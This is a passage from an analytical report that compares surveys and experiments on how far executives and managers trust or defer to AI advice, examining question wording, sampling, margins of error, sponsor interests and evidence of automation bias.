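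Elliott's other explanation is job security. He thinks that when executives use output they doubt, it is "almost certainly" because they worry less that a mistake will cost them their job. They also have little fear that AI will replace them, whereas the 91 workers whom Charter interviewed separately described a tension between getting better with AI and realising how much could be done without them. Fear of being replaced could well explain why staff are gloomier about AI. It is less obvious why it would make them doubt AI's judgment, since people who expect AI to take their jobs presumably think it can do those jobs quite well.

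Charter's survey counts against all of these explanations, because the executives in it did not trust AI more than the managers did. Managers usually work closer to the detail than executives and have less reason to feel safe in their jobs, so if either distance from the detail or job security were the main cause, executives should trust AI more. Perhaps the cause is managing other people. Managers and executives both spend much of their time approving work they didn't do themselves, and accepting an AI's answer may feel much the same. This is a guess, but it fits the figures better.

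Leaders may also trust AI more because they use it more. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees. By early 2026, a little over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, compared with a little over 20% of individual contributors. Charter surveyed only people who used AI at work, but the executives may still have used it more often than the staff. Even if they did, we wouldn't know whether using AI had led them to trust it or the other way round.

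General optimism about AI could also influence executives' answers. In Charter's survey, 85% of executives were at least somewhat optimistic about AI's impact on their organisation, compared with 56% of employees. Someone who feels good about AI in general may agree that its judgment is better than her own without having a particular decision in mind.

Some of the gap may come from what people are willing to admit. International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026) reports that 36% of AI users in the Charter survey had hidden their use of it from a manager, colleague or client, most often because they feared looking incompetent. Employees with that fear might be reluctant to tell a pollster that they trust AI over themselves, while executives might expect the same answer to make them look modern.

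Age seems to be the only possible explanation that has been checked against data. Elliott told Batchelder that Charter found sharper divides by career stage than by age, so the gap is probably not just a difference between generations. Batchelder also cites a Gallup survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, in which 69% of those with jobs trusted work done without AI more than work done with its help. That is consistent with young staff being sceptical, but the survey didn't include older people, so it can't show that the young are more sceptical than their elders.

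The table sets out what each survey asked and found.

| Survey | Pollster and date | Who answered | Kind of question | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, cited by Deloitte | 2023 | Business leaders | Past decisions | 85% regretted or questioned decisions; 72% had been unable to decide because of too much data or too little trust in it |
| SAP | Wakefield Research, December 2024 | 300 C-level executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | Hypothetical choices and stated trust | 44% would drop a planned decision on AI advice; 38% would let AI decide for them; 74% had more confidence in AI's advice than in that of people close to them; 55% worked at firms where AI insights had replaced or frequently bypassed usual decision-making |
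| Confluent | 3Gem, second half of 2025 | 200 UK private-sector leaders | Current habits | 62% used AI for most decisions; 70% second-guessed themselves when AI disagreed; 65% reported less collaboration; 46% relied on AI more than on colleagues; 27% used it for matters such as hiring and firing |
| WalkMe | Unnamed agency, first quarter of 2026 | 1,700 senior leaders and 2,050 workers in 14 countries | Stated trust | 61% of leaders and 9% of workers trusted AI with important work |
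| Charter, reported by Peck | Charter, August 2026 | 5,002 US office workers who used AI | Stated trust | 32.8% of executives, 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of other staff trusted AI over their own judgment |
| GWI, reported by ITPro | GWI, 2026 | UK business leaders | Past decisions | 56% had based a major decision on an AI insight that proved wrong or misleading |

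## Surveys in which executives say they check AI or rarely use it

Executives appear more cautious in other surveys. Most of the chief executives polled for the software company Dataiku said they question what AI tells them, and most of the senior executives in a study run with three central banks used AI for an hour a week or less. The central-bank study has a much better sample, but it covers how long executives used AI, not what they did with its advice.

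### Chief executives who question AI

Dataiku's press release *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey of 900 chief executives of companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They answered online between 2 February and 2 March 2026, and 80% said they actively questioned or challenged AI outputs.

In an article on the same survey, Dataiku adds that only 4% of the chief executives surveyed never ask for a justification of AI-driven recommendations, and calls this "near-universal scrutiny". That overstates the finding, because the other 96% include anyone who asks even occasionally.

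It also matters who provides the justification. If our retail executive asks her head of international sales to justify the AI's advice against the foreign shops, she may hear a fact that the AI missed, whereas the AI may just give her more fluent prose. Okumura's models became more careful when asked to reconsider cause and effect, but that is a more specific request than "justify this".

The figures on human approval are harder to interpret. According to Dataiku, 51% of the chief executives require a person to approve business-critical decisions, and 34% work under a model in which AI recommends and humans approve. Dataiku's descriptions don't make clear whether these groups overlap. If the 34% are part of the 51%, almost half of the chief executives did not say they require a person's approval even for critical decisions, which would be alarming. If the two groups chose different answers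 to one question, they add up to 85%, which would be unremarkable.

Even a strict approval rule doesn't show how often people reject AI recommendations or whether they are right to, and neither do the chief executives' answers about questioning AI.

Dataiku also asked how many decisions AI affects. Its press release says AI influences "more than 40 business-critical decisions" that a chief executive personally makes each year. The article says AI influences or informs, at some level, up to an average of 40 business decisions a year. The article's claim is much weaker, since a sales chart produced by AI could inform a decision at some level without changing it. We also don't know how many decisions these executives make in total, so 40 could be most of their important decisions or only a small share.

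The article then argues that chief executives can't keep checking AI by hand at this volume and need better governance systems, which Dataiku sells. But forty decisions a year is fewer than one a week, and a chief executive with a staff should be able to check that many, at least for decisions as large as opening twenty shops. The argument is stronger for AI agents, which could take thousands of small actions that no chief executive would see.

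Eighty percent of these chief executives said their own job would be at risk by the end of 2026 if AI failed to deliver. That pressure might make them check its advice more carefully, but it might also encourage them to show their boards that they use it. Ninety-four percent said they would be comfortable telling the board that AI had influenced a strategic recommendation.

### Did confidence in AI fall between 2025 and 2026?

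Dataiku had commissioned a similar survey a year earlier, and two results look like a sharp loss of confidence. The share of chief executives who believed an AI agent could give advice as good as or better than a board member's fell from 94% to 83%. The share who believed AI could plan strategy as well as or better than an executive fell from 89% to 76%. Dataiku concludes that caution is "hardening".

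However, the two samples came from different sets of countries. For Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025), The Harris Poll questioned 504 chief executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. In 2026 it added the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The companies were roughly comparable in size. In both surveys, every company had to have more than 500 employees and revenue of more than $500 million or a local equivalent, except that in 2025 European companies needed only £250 million or €250 million.

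The new countries could account for the whole fall. If they made up half of the 2026 sample and agreement in the original four stayed at 94%, agreement of 72% among chief executives in the new countries would bring the overall figure down to 83%. For strategic planning, the equivalent figure in the new countries would be 63%. Differences that large between countries are quite possible. Confidence may instead have fallen everywhere, and comparing results over time in the original four countries alone would show which explanation is right.

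The strategy question was also easy to agree with. In 2025, chief executives were asked whether AI could match or beat "one or more" of their company's executives, from vice presidents upwards. A large company may have dozens of these, so a chief executive could agree while thinking of only the weakest planner. Dataiku's 2026 article shortens this to a "better strategic plan than an executive", which makes the belief sound stronger than it was.

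Whatever happened between the two surveys, 83% and 76% are still very high. Most of these chief executives thought AI could advise as well as a board member, and most said they questioned its outputs. These views are compatible, since a sensible chief executive also questions her board members.

### Trusting AI to act alone

Executives are much warier of letting AI act without supervision. In a 2026 survey by TCS, an IT-services company, only 10% were confident in AI handling complex tasks unsupervised. A 2025 survey by Workato, which sells automation software, and Harvard Business Review's research arm found that only 6% fully trusted AI agents with core processes. In the SAS survey, by contrast, 66% of decision-makers trusted agents. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap, because people can trust an agent to book travel without fully trusting it to run the payroll.

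Low trust in agents is weak evidence that executives resist AI's advice. Our retail executive might refuse to let an agent cancel the leases on her new shops, then defer completely to its recommendation and cancel them herself.

Companies may deploy AI agents even when their chief executives are wary of them. In Dataiku's 2026 survey, only 31% of chief executives were confident about deploying agents at scale, down from 41% in the earlier sample, but 83% still expected to put them into full production that year. Dataiku also reports that only 25% of chief information officers could monitor all their agents in real time. A chief executive may therefore insist on approving the recommendations that reach her while agents elsewhere in the company act on many more that she never sees.

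### How much time executives spend using AI

The best evidence on how much executives use AI comes from a team that includes Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist known for his research on remote work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper that has not gone through peer review, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how often respondents "personally use artificial intelligence technologies in a typical working week". The answers were:

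- not at all: 28%
- up to one hour: 41%
- one to five hours: 24%
- more than five hours: 7%

Charter, in a column on a talk by Bloom, wrote that 69% of executives use AI for less than an hour a week and that 28% don't use it at all. The 28% are part of the 69%, and the remaining 31% of executives use AI for more than an hour a week. The share of firms in the study that use some form of AI, which could be a warehouse robot, is also 69%, but only 41% of firms used language models to generate text.

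Yotzov and colleagues estimated that the executives used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, counting "up to one hour" as half an hour, "one to five hours" as three and "more than five" as seven and a half. On those assumptions, the 31% who used AI for more than an hour accounted for about 86% of the total time, so most executives used it for much less time than the average.

Chief executives used AI more than other respondents. In the UK, 15% of them used it for more than five hours a week, compared with 3% of finance chiefs. The overall UK figures probably understate how much chief executives use AI, because finance chiefs have made up about 64% of the UK panel over the years and chief executives only about 14%. Even so, 58% of the UK chief executives used it for an hour or less a week.

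Use was also rising quickly. From February and March 2025 to the following winter, the share of UK respondents who did not use AI fell from 45% to 25%, and average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. This trend is more reliable than Dataiku's because the Bank of England asked the same panel in one country the same question. The figures are now about nine to eleven months old, so executives probably use AI more today than the 28% and 1.5 hours suggest. In slides from June 2026, Yotzov and colleagues planned another round for May to July that would add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea.

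The researchers also surveyed about 3,000 US employees, who used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, about the same as the 1.7 hours for US executives. The questions differed slightly, since employees reported their time on generative AI in the previous week, while executives reported their time on any kind of AI in a typical week. Makridis's analysis of the Gallup surveys seems to contradict this result, because senior leaders in those surveys were about twice as likely as individual contributors to use AI frequently. Both results could be right if leaders often use AI for a few minutes while a smaller number of employees use it for hours.

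### Why an hour a week could still matter

Time spent with AI is a poor measure of deference. The retail executive could paste in her plan, read the recommendation and abandon twenty shops in fifteen minutes. Someone else might spend five hours a week having AI tidy her emails without ever consulting it on a decision.

An average of 1.5 hours of AI use a week comes to about 78 hours a year. If AI affects 40 of an executive's decisions a year, as chief executives in Dataiku's survey reported, that would allow almost two hours for each decision. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples, but it shows that AI can influence important decisions even when executives use it for only a short time each week.

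The question also covered only personal use. An executive who never opens a chatbot may still read a market assessment that her strategy team wrote with one. If she follows its recommendation, she may be deferring to AI without knowing it. She would truthfully answer "not at all", and no survey of her own habits could detect this.

Still, the results limit how much executives can have deferred directly to AI. The 28% who did not use it could not have followed advice they had personally asked it for. Another 41% used it for at most an hour a week, and presumably spent some of that time drafting and summarising.

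About 89% of the executives also said AI had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had made no difference to the number of employees. AI had therefore probably not yet transformed how most of these firms were run. The figures are weaker evidence about whether executives deferred to AI on particular decisions, because an executive can follow an AI's recommendation and get about the same result as she would have on her own.

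### How the researchers recruited executives

Senior executives are hard to survey because they are busy and because other people may pose as executives to collect the fee. Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of narrowly defined groups. They avoid much of this risk by using panels that already existed for economic research.

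The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta finds possible participants for its online panel in public and commercial records. Its recruiters telephone them to confirm their position and company before adding them. The Bank of England recruits its panel in much the same way, with a team at the University of Nottingham making the calls. Neither bank pays its panel members. The researchers say US executives take part to share their views, keep up their relationship with the Federal Reserve and see the results, and perhaps out of civic duty.

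Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, draws firms for its survey from the national business register. Macquarie University runs the Australian survey without a central bank's involvement and includes checks for false answers. The samples were about 1,100 firms in the US, 2,000 in the UK, 2,700 in Germany and 600 in Australia. Average AI use ranged only from 1.4 to 1.7 hours a week across the four countries, so the mix of countries has little effect on the main result.

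Many of the firms were much smaller than those in Dataiku's survey. The researchers say they sampled randomly from firms with at least ten employees, though the German survey accepts smaller ones. They give the median size as about 100 employees in the paper and 250 in the slides. In every country except Australia, they gave more weight to firms with more employees, so the percentages don't describe only small businesses.

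To check the quality of the panels, the researchers compared ten years of answers about sales and employment with official US and UK statistics, and the two rose and fell together. The researchers had first adjusted the panel figures to have the same average and spread as the official ones, so the comparison confirms the timing of the changes but not their size. In the UK, individual firms' answers also closely matched their published accounts. Impostors would struggle to produce that result, so we can be fairly confident that the respondents knew their companies.

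None of these checks can show that the panel members are typical in their use of AI. People who answer a central bank's questions every month without pay may be more conscientious than other executives, or slower to take up new tools. Still, the panel's recruitment is far more transparent than that of most commercial surveys, which describe only briefly how they found their executives.

The main surveys compare as follows.

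| Survey | Pollster and date | Who answered | Kind of question | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku, 2025 | The Harris Poll, January to February 2025 | 504 chief executives of large companies in four countries | Beliefs about AI's ability | 94% thought AI could counsel as well as or better than a board member; 89% thought it could plan as well as or better than one or more executives |
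| Dataiku, 2026 | The Harris Poll, February to March 2026 | 900 chief executives of large companies in eight countries | Beliefs and reported habits | 83% and 76% on the same two beliefs; 80% questioned AI outputs; 4% never asked for a justification; 51% kept humans in the loop on critical decisions; 34% had AI recommend and humans approve |
| SAS, reported by Semafor | 2026 | 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries | Stated trust | About three-quarters trusted generative AI; 66% trusted AI agents |
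| Yotzov and colleagues | Three central-bank panels and Macquarie University, November 2025 to January 2026 | Senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries | Time spent using AI | 69% used AI for an hour a week or less, including 28% who did not use it; the average was 1.5 hours |

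## Why the surveys disagree and what they can show

The surveys seem to contradict each other largely because they asked about different things, and journalists reported them all as "trust in AI". One executive could truthfully give most of the answers in the last two sections. She might be willing to drop a plan on AI advice, question much of what the AI tells her and use it for only half an hour a week. Loose wording, unusual samples and the interests of the companies that paid for the surveys probably explain much of the remaining disagreement.

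### One figure, several wordings

Some of the best-known figures have circulated in two versions that measure different things. The table compares SAP's and Confluent's press releases with other descriptions of the same results.

| Figure | In the press release | What that would measure | Elsewhere | What that would measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP, 44% | Would "override" their planned decision "based on AI insights" | Willingness to change one's mind | Would trust generative AI "to override" it | Willingness to let AI decide |
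| SAP, 74% | More confidence in AI's advice than in "family and friends" | Preference for AI over people outside the business | More confidence in it than in "colleagues and friends" | Preference for AI over people who may know the business |
| Confluent, 62% | Use AI for "the majority of their decisions" | How often leaders use AI | Use AI "to make their decisions" | Whether they use it at all |
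| Confluent, 46% | "Now rely more on AI" than on colleagues' advice | A current habit | "Would rely on AI advice" over colleagues' | A guess about one's own behaviour |

The other versions of the two SAP figures come from SAP's own one-page summary. Even the press release's wording covers more than deference, because an "insight" could be a fact, such as a new import duty that would make the foreign shops unprofitable. If our retail executive confirms the duty and cancels her plan, she has learned something and used her own judgment, but SAP counts her answer the same as if she had deferred by canceling only because the AI recommended it.

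The vaguer wording of the 62% figure comes from Confluent's web page for its report, and it could cover a leader who had consulted AI on a single decision. Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* applies the figure to businesses that have adopted AI. However, Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* quotes Confluent as finding that 62% of executives use AI for the majority of their decisions and 18% don't use it at all. That supports the wording in the press release and suggests that the 62% is a share of all 200 leaders.

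The 18% of leaders who don't use AI also make it harder to interpret the 70% who second-guess themselves when AI disagrees with them. If the 70% refers to all 200 leaders, it represents 140 people. About 164 of the leaders use AI, so if all 140 were users, about 85% of users second-guess themselves. That share would be lower if some of the 140 were non-users, who may have imagined a conflict or seen an AI's recommendation that a colleague showed them. If Confluent asked only users, the 70% equals about 57% of all leaders.

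Journalists sometimes add details to survey findings. Sabah's *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?* (2026), a Turkish newspaper article about the Charter survey, says that a third of executives trust AI over their own judgment "in critical decisions". The Axios report it draws on gives the figure without that limit. The difference matters because an executive could trust AI over her own judgment on spelling and sales forecasts but not on whether to close a factory.

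### Can AI really be part of most decisions?

Confluent's 62% is hard to reconcile with other surveys if we take it literally. Suppose a managing director makes five decisions on each of 230 working days, or 1,150 a year. A majority would be at least 576 decisions. The chief executives in Dataiku's survey said AI influenced or informed up to an average of 40 decisions a year, which would be about 3% of the total.

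The time executives use AI doesn't fit well with 576 decisions either. UK executives in the central-bank study used AI for an average of 1.4 hours a week in the winter of 2025–26, shortly after Confluent's survey. Over 46 working weeks, that leaves less than seven minutes per decision, even if they used AI for nothing else. Someone who used it for half an hour a week would have little more than two minutes, which is enough to ask a quick question but hardly enough to paste in a plan and examine the answer.

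Confluent may have surveyed unusually keen users of AI, although 18% of its leaders didn't use AI, compared with 25% of the UK executives in the central-bank study, so the two groups may not be very different. The chief executives in the UK study are a closer match for Confluent's leaders, and only 42% of them used AI for more than an hour a week. If the same share of Confluent's leaders did, at least 20% of them must have used AI for most of their decisions while spending an hour a week or less on it.

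Loose wording could account for this. Leaders who hear "decisions" may think only of the big ones. If a managing director makes 60 big decisions a year and AI informs 40 of them, she can truthfully say she uses it for most of her decisions, and her answer also fits Dataiku's figure. She may also count decisions for which her staff used AI to prepare the papers, which takes none of her own time. The 62% is believable on either reading, but we still can't tell from it whether the AI's recommendation changed anything.

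### Margins of error

Even a perfectly worded question gives a slightly different result each time pollsters put it to a new sample. They usually express this uncertainty as a margin of error:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

p is the share of respondents who gave a certain answer, and n is the number of respondents. With the multiplier of 1.96, the range around the survey's figure should contain the true share in about 95 of 100 surveys. The margin is widest when p is 50%, so pollsters usually quote it for that value.

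SAP states a margin of error of 3.1 points for its 300 interviews, but the standard formula gives about 5.7. A margin of 3.1 would normally require about 1,000 interviews. It could also be correct if SAP interviewed most of the executives it wanted to describe, because sampling error shrinks as a survey covers more of its population. But then US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion could have only about 430 top executives in total, fewer than one for each company in the Fortune 500.

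With the correct margin, SAP's 44% becomes a range of about 38 to 50%, which is still a large minority. Confluent's 62%, from a sample of 200, has a margin of about 6.7 points, so its range is about 55 to 69%.

To compare two groups, we can divide the difference between them by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

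In Charter's survey, 34.8% of 1,547 managers and 32.8% of 503 executives trusted AI over their own judgment. This 2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so z, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 0.8. Statisticians usually treat a difference as too large to put down to chance when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so we can't tell whether managers or executives trust AI more. Executives and the 2,952 individual contributors differed by 16.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. That difference is far too large to be chance, with a z of about 7.5.

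### Who answers the surveys

Margin of error formulas assume that the pollster chose people at random from the whole group of interest. Commercial pollsters often use opt-in panels instead, made up of people who volunteered to answer surveys, and busy executives can ignore invitations. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the result will be wrong by an amount that the margin of error doesn't include.

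Suppose 28% of top executives would drop a planned decision if AI advised against it, and their greater interest in AI makes them twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about it. The survey would then put the share who would drop the decision at 44%. Interviewing 10,000 executives in the same way would shrink the margin of error to about one point, but the result would still be 44%.

SAP's respondents seem to have been unusually keen on AI. In December 2024, according to SAP, 48% of them used generative AI daily and another 15% appear to have used it several times a day. A few months later, 45% of the UK executives in the central-bank study said they didn't use AI at all in a typical week. Some of this difference is probably real, since SAP surveyed only very large US companies, and Yotzov and colleagues found that larger firms were more likely to use AI. But the gap seems too wide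 for company size and country to explain all of it.

Yotzov and colleagues also show that surveys can differ widely on whether a business uses AI, a much simpler question than whether executives trust it. The consulting firm McKinsey put the share of businesses using AI at 88% in a paid internet survey in 2025, while a US Census Bureau survey put it at about 18% in December of that year. The researchers doubt that everyone in paid surveys is really an executive, but note that the people who answer the Census survey usually aren't executives either and may not know what their firm uses. Their own figure for US firms was 78%, much closer to McKinsey's, so a commercial survey isn't always the less accurate one.

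### The tendency to agree

Some people agree with almost any survey statement, out of politeness, haste or lack of interest. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. They can test for it by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If 70% of the first half agree that "AI's judgment is often better than mine" and 60% of the second half agree that "my judgment is often better than AI's", many respondents would probably agree with either statement.

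None of the published results for these surveys include such a test, but some of Confluent's figures look suspicious. Sim reports that 75% of the leaders regretted decisions they had made too quickly and 71% regretted acting too slowly, so at least 46% must have said both. We would expect this from people who agree easily, though it isn't proof, because a person can have both regrets. In Salivio's report on the same survey, between 83% and 94% agreed with each of several statements in favour of data-streaming engineers.

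Agreement bias could inflate the cautious results too. If people tend to agree with whatever they hear, the same people will report trusting AI in a survey about trust and checking it in a survey about checking. A chief executive who says she questions AI outputs also sounds responsible, and she loses nothing by saying so.

A pollster can reduce the problem by making people choose between two options, such as "I would normally follow my own judgment" and "I would normally follow the AI's". Asking for something specific, such as the number of hours they used AI, also helps because there is no statement to agree with. That is one reason to give the central-bank study more weight.

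### What the sponsors sell

SAP, Confluent and Dataiku each sell a remedy for the problem their survey found. SAP and Confluent found that leaders rely on AI, and they sell software that supplies it with better data. Dataiku found that chief executives are wary of AI, and it sells tools for governing it. A sponsor can benefit from either finding, so we can't assume that every software company wants to exaggerate deference.

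A sponsor can influence the results without falsifying anything, because it chooses what to ask. Dataiku reports that 39% of chief executives chose governance as what matters most for AI success, 34% chose people and 28% chose orchestration, meaning the coordination of AI systems. It concludes that "control, not capability, is the limiting factor". But the three figures add up to 101%, which suggests that these were the only options and that nobody could choose more capable AI.

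Some sponsors have published results that look bad for their own industry. According to Lichtenberg (2025), Amazon Web Services helped pay for the Workato survey in which only 6% of respondents fully trusted AI agents with core processes. Workato sells automation, and Amazon Web Services sells the computing power behind it.

The consulting firm KUNGFU.AI used SAP's pollster, Wakefield Research, for *C-Suite Leaders Admit Overstating Confidence in Their AI Strategy, New Survey Finds* (2026). The survey covered the same number of top US executives as SAP's, but at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Seventy-four percent said they had projected more confidence in their AI strategy than they felt, and 79 percent said they would fundamentally change how their organisation had invested in AI if they could start again.

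These results are good evidence that sponsors don't publish only praise for AI, but weaker evidence that they publish results against their own interests. A consulting firm like KUNGFU.AI can offer its help to executives who are unsure of their strategy. A finding that executives were managing well without advice would have been more inconvenient for the firm.

The 74% also gives some reason to doubt what executives tell pollsters about AI, since people who overstate their confidence to boards and investors might do the same in a survey. But these executives admitted the exaggeration to a pollster, so they may be more candid in surveys than with boards and investors. Their confidence in a strategy also differs from their trust in a particular piece of advice.

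### How well stated trust predicts behaviour

Even a survey with a random sample, neutral questions and no sponsor would only record what executives say, and research on automation suggests that this is a poor guide to what they do. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in an automated system and their dependence on it. On average, the correlation was "quite low". It was a moderate 0.425 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, but that experiment found a weaker correlation, of 0.26, between people's stated reliance on the AI and how often they used its explanations to decide.

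Patton and Wickens also found that making a system more reliable raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as their use of it. If executives react the same way, their stated trust will rise faster than their deference as AI improves. A jump in trust from one annual survey to the next would then exaggerate the change in behaviour.

The timing of the question may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* cites earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict whether they relied on an AI. In its own experiment, people instead reported how much they trusted the AI after each decision, to test whether that would predict their next decision. Executives are usually not making a decision when they answer a survey, so their answers may be closer to a general attitude.

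Charter asked people to compare AI's judgment with their own, which may predict behaviour better than most survey questions do. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments in which people managed a warehouse or looked for hostile ships and could choose to use an automated aid. Whether they used it depended on the gap between their trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves. Someone who trusts AI a lot may still ignore it if she trusts herself more. But self-confidence depends on the task, and Charter's figure doesn't distinguish between tasks an executive knows well and those she doesn't.

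Attitudes can still predict some mistakes. ITPro describes research from Lancaster University in which people had to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with more positive attitudes to AI did worse, but only when their guidance came from AI rather than a human. Beck and colleagues also found that people who viewed AI favourably missed more of its errors. Executives who say they trust AI may therefore be somewhat more likely to follow its bad advice, though we can't use their answers to estimate how often they do.

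### Why none of the surveys measures automation bias

None of these surveys recorded whether the AI was right in individual decisions, so none measures automation bias. The 44% who would drop a plan on AI advice may be right or wrong to do so, and some of the executives who question AI outputs may be rejecting good advice. Even the GWI survey, which covered output that later proved wrong, relied on leaders to notice the error and didn't count how often they rejected the AI's advice.

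Leaders may not be able to supply this information even if a pollster asks. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI. In the early discussions, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the AI with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the AI's record made no reliable difference.

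The participants in the first experiment were students, and the questions were puzzles on subjects such as physics and probability. But executives often get even less feedback, because a plan they cancel produces no results. They could follow bad advice for years and still report in good faith that the AI had helped them.

A better survey would ask executives about the last important decision on which they consulted AI, including what they had planned beforehand, what the AI recommended, what they did and what happened next. Their memories might be unreliable, and some outcomes would remain unknown, but the answers would at least distinguish deference from agreement and show how often anyone found out whether the AI was right.

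## Experiments with managers and executives

Experiments can fill gaps in the survey evidence, but senior executives rarely take part in them. Most of the experimental evidence comes from managers recruited online, other professionals and members of the public.

### An AI adviser against a human one

Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives a short written scenario in which they had to judge an investment in research and development. Their advice came from either an AI-based system or a person. They were more willing to act on the AI's advice, and they also thought more highly of the resulting decision.

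Keding and Meissner attribute the effect to two beliefs: the executives trusted the AI adviser more, and they saw a decision process that included AI as more structured. The second belief could do harm on its own, because if our retail executive thinks that consulting an AI makes her decision more rigorous, she may see less need to check the sales figures herself.

The paper calls this "overreliance", but the investment was hypothetical and had no outcome, so we can't tell whether the executives who followed the AI chose badly. "Algorithm appreciation" is a better description. The result is consistent with SAP's survey, in which most executives trusted AI's advice more than advice from people close to them. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so few of the executives can have used an AI that could discuss a decision with them.

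Managers are less favorable to machines when asked how much say a machine should have. In another 2021 study, Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues gave managers scenarios that divided the weight in a decision between people and a machine in different proportions. The managers found the arrangement more acceptable as the human share rose to about 70%, but further increases made little difference, so they were content for the machine to have about 30% of the say.

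That is close to the 30 to 35% of the way that people typically move toward another person's estimate, according to Logg and colleagues. But Haesevoets and colleagues measured which arrangements managers would accept, not how they use advice. A manager could insist on holding the majority vote and still follow the AI nearly every time, because her vote matters only when she disagrees.

### Managers who wrote a strategy with AI

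*Beyond Black Boxes*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, tested whether AI improves managers' plans or only their confidence in them. In December 2024, the researchers recruited 976 managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it.

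The participants then revised their plans. Some had no help, and others could chat with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The rest used an "agentic" system, built on the same model, that sent each request either to an assistant that generated strategies or to one that explained and coached. Two experts rated every plan before and after revision, without knowing who had used AI.

| Change compared with managers who had no AI | GPT-4o | Agentic system |
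|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of the plan (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 (no reliable change) |
| Manager's own estimate of success (0 to 100%) | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |

With GPT-4o, managers wrote slightly better plans and became slightly more confident, which is reasonable. With the agentic system, they became just as confident but their plans were no better, so their feeling that the AI had helped was a poor guide to whether it had. The same caution applies to Confluent's poll, in which leaders said they feel less stressed when AI backs them up.

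Among the 184 participants with at least ten years of management experience, the agentic system raised the experts' ratings of their plans by 0.42. According to the paper's abstract, these managers improved "without confidence inflation", but in the detailed results their confidence rose by 0.39, more than the average participant's. Some extra confidence was justified, since their plans did improve.

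The 113 participants with PhDs fared worse with the agentic system. Their estimates of success rose by 8.4 points, but quality did not reliably improve. They seem to have questioned the system very little, since 64% of those who used it asked it only one thing, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o. Experienced managers more often asked the system to evaluate or refine their own work. Each condition had only about 40 PhD holders and 60 experienced managers, so these differences need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

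After a single session, participants' self-reported tendency to rely on AI also rose by 0.37 points more on a seven-point scale among those who used GPT-4o than among those who had no AI. The difference was 0.18 points for those who used the agentic system.

The participants had managed people for only four years on average, and no company depended on their plans. The researchers deliberately made an effect hard to find by setting a fairly simple problem and using only three of the agentic system's ten assistants. The AI helped write a plan instead of recommending for or against one, so the experiment is better evidence of misplaced confidence than of deference.

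### Screening new ventures

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied deference to AI using 48 entries to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, a competition for social ventures run by MIT Solve. The 228 screeners had to decide which entries should advance to the next round. The researchers counted 72 of them as experts because they were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers. The other 156 were community screeners.

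GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had recommended whether each entry should pass or fail. Screeners judged some entries without AI, some with the recommendation alone, and some with the recommendation and a written rationale. Lane and Boussioux's *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later version of the study, reports 3,002 decisions in all.

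Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on a matter of judgment, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. Seeing a rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or rejecting it on grounds that could be checked. Experts and non-experts behaved alike.

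This is troubling because the rationale was text GPT-4 generated to fit its recommendation, and it did not show how the model had reached that recommendation.

The researchers later compared the screeners' decisions with those of four human experts to find out whether the screeners were right to follow the AI. The consultancy Okoone's article on this analysis, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, reports that the recommendation alone brought screeners' decisions closer to the experts'. Adding the rationale cancelled that gain, as screeners let through fewer weak entries but rejected more that the experts would have advanced.

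Okoone also reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without a rationale, and 54% of the time when they didn't. The article says they "accepted" 67% of recommendations overall, but that is close to the average of the three conditions, so it probably includes decisions by screeners who saw no recommendation.

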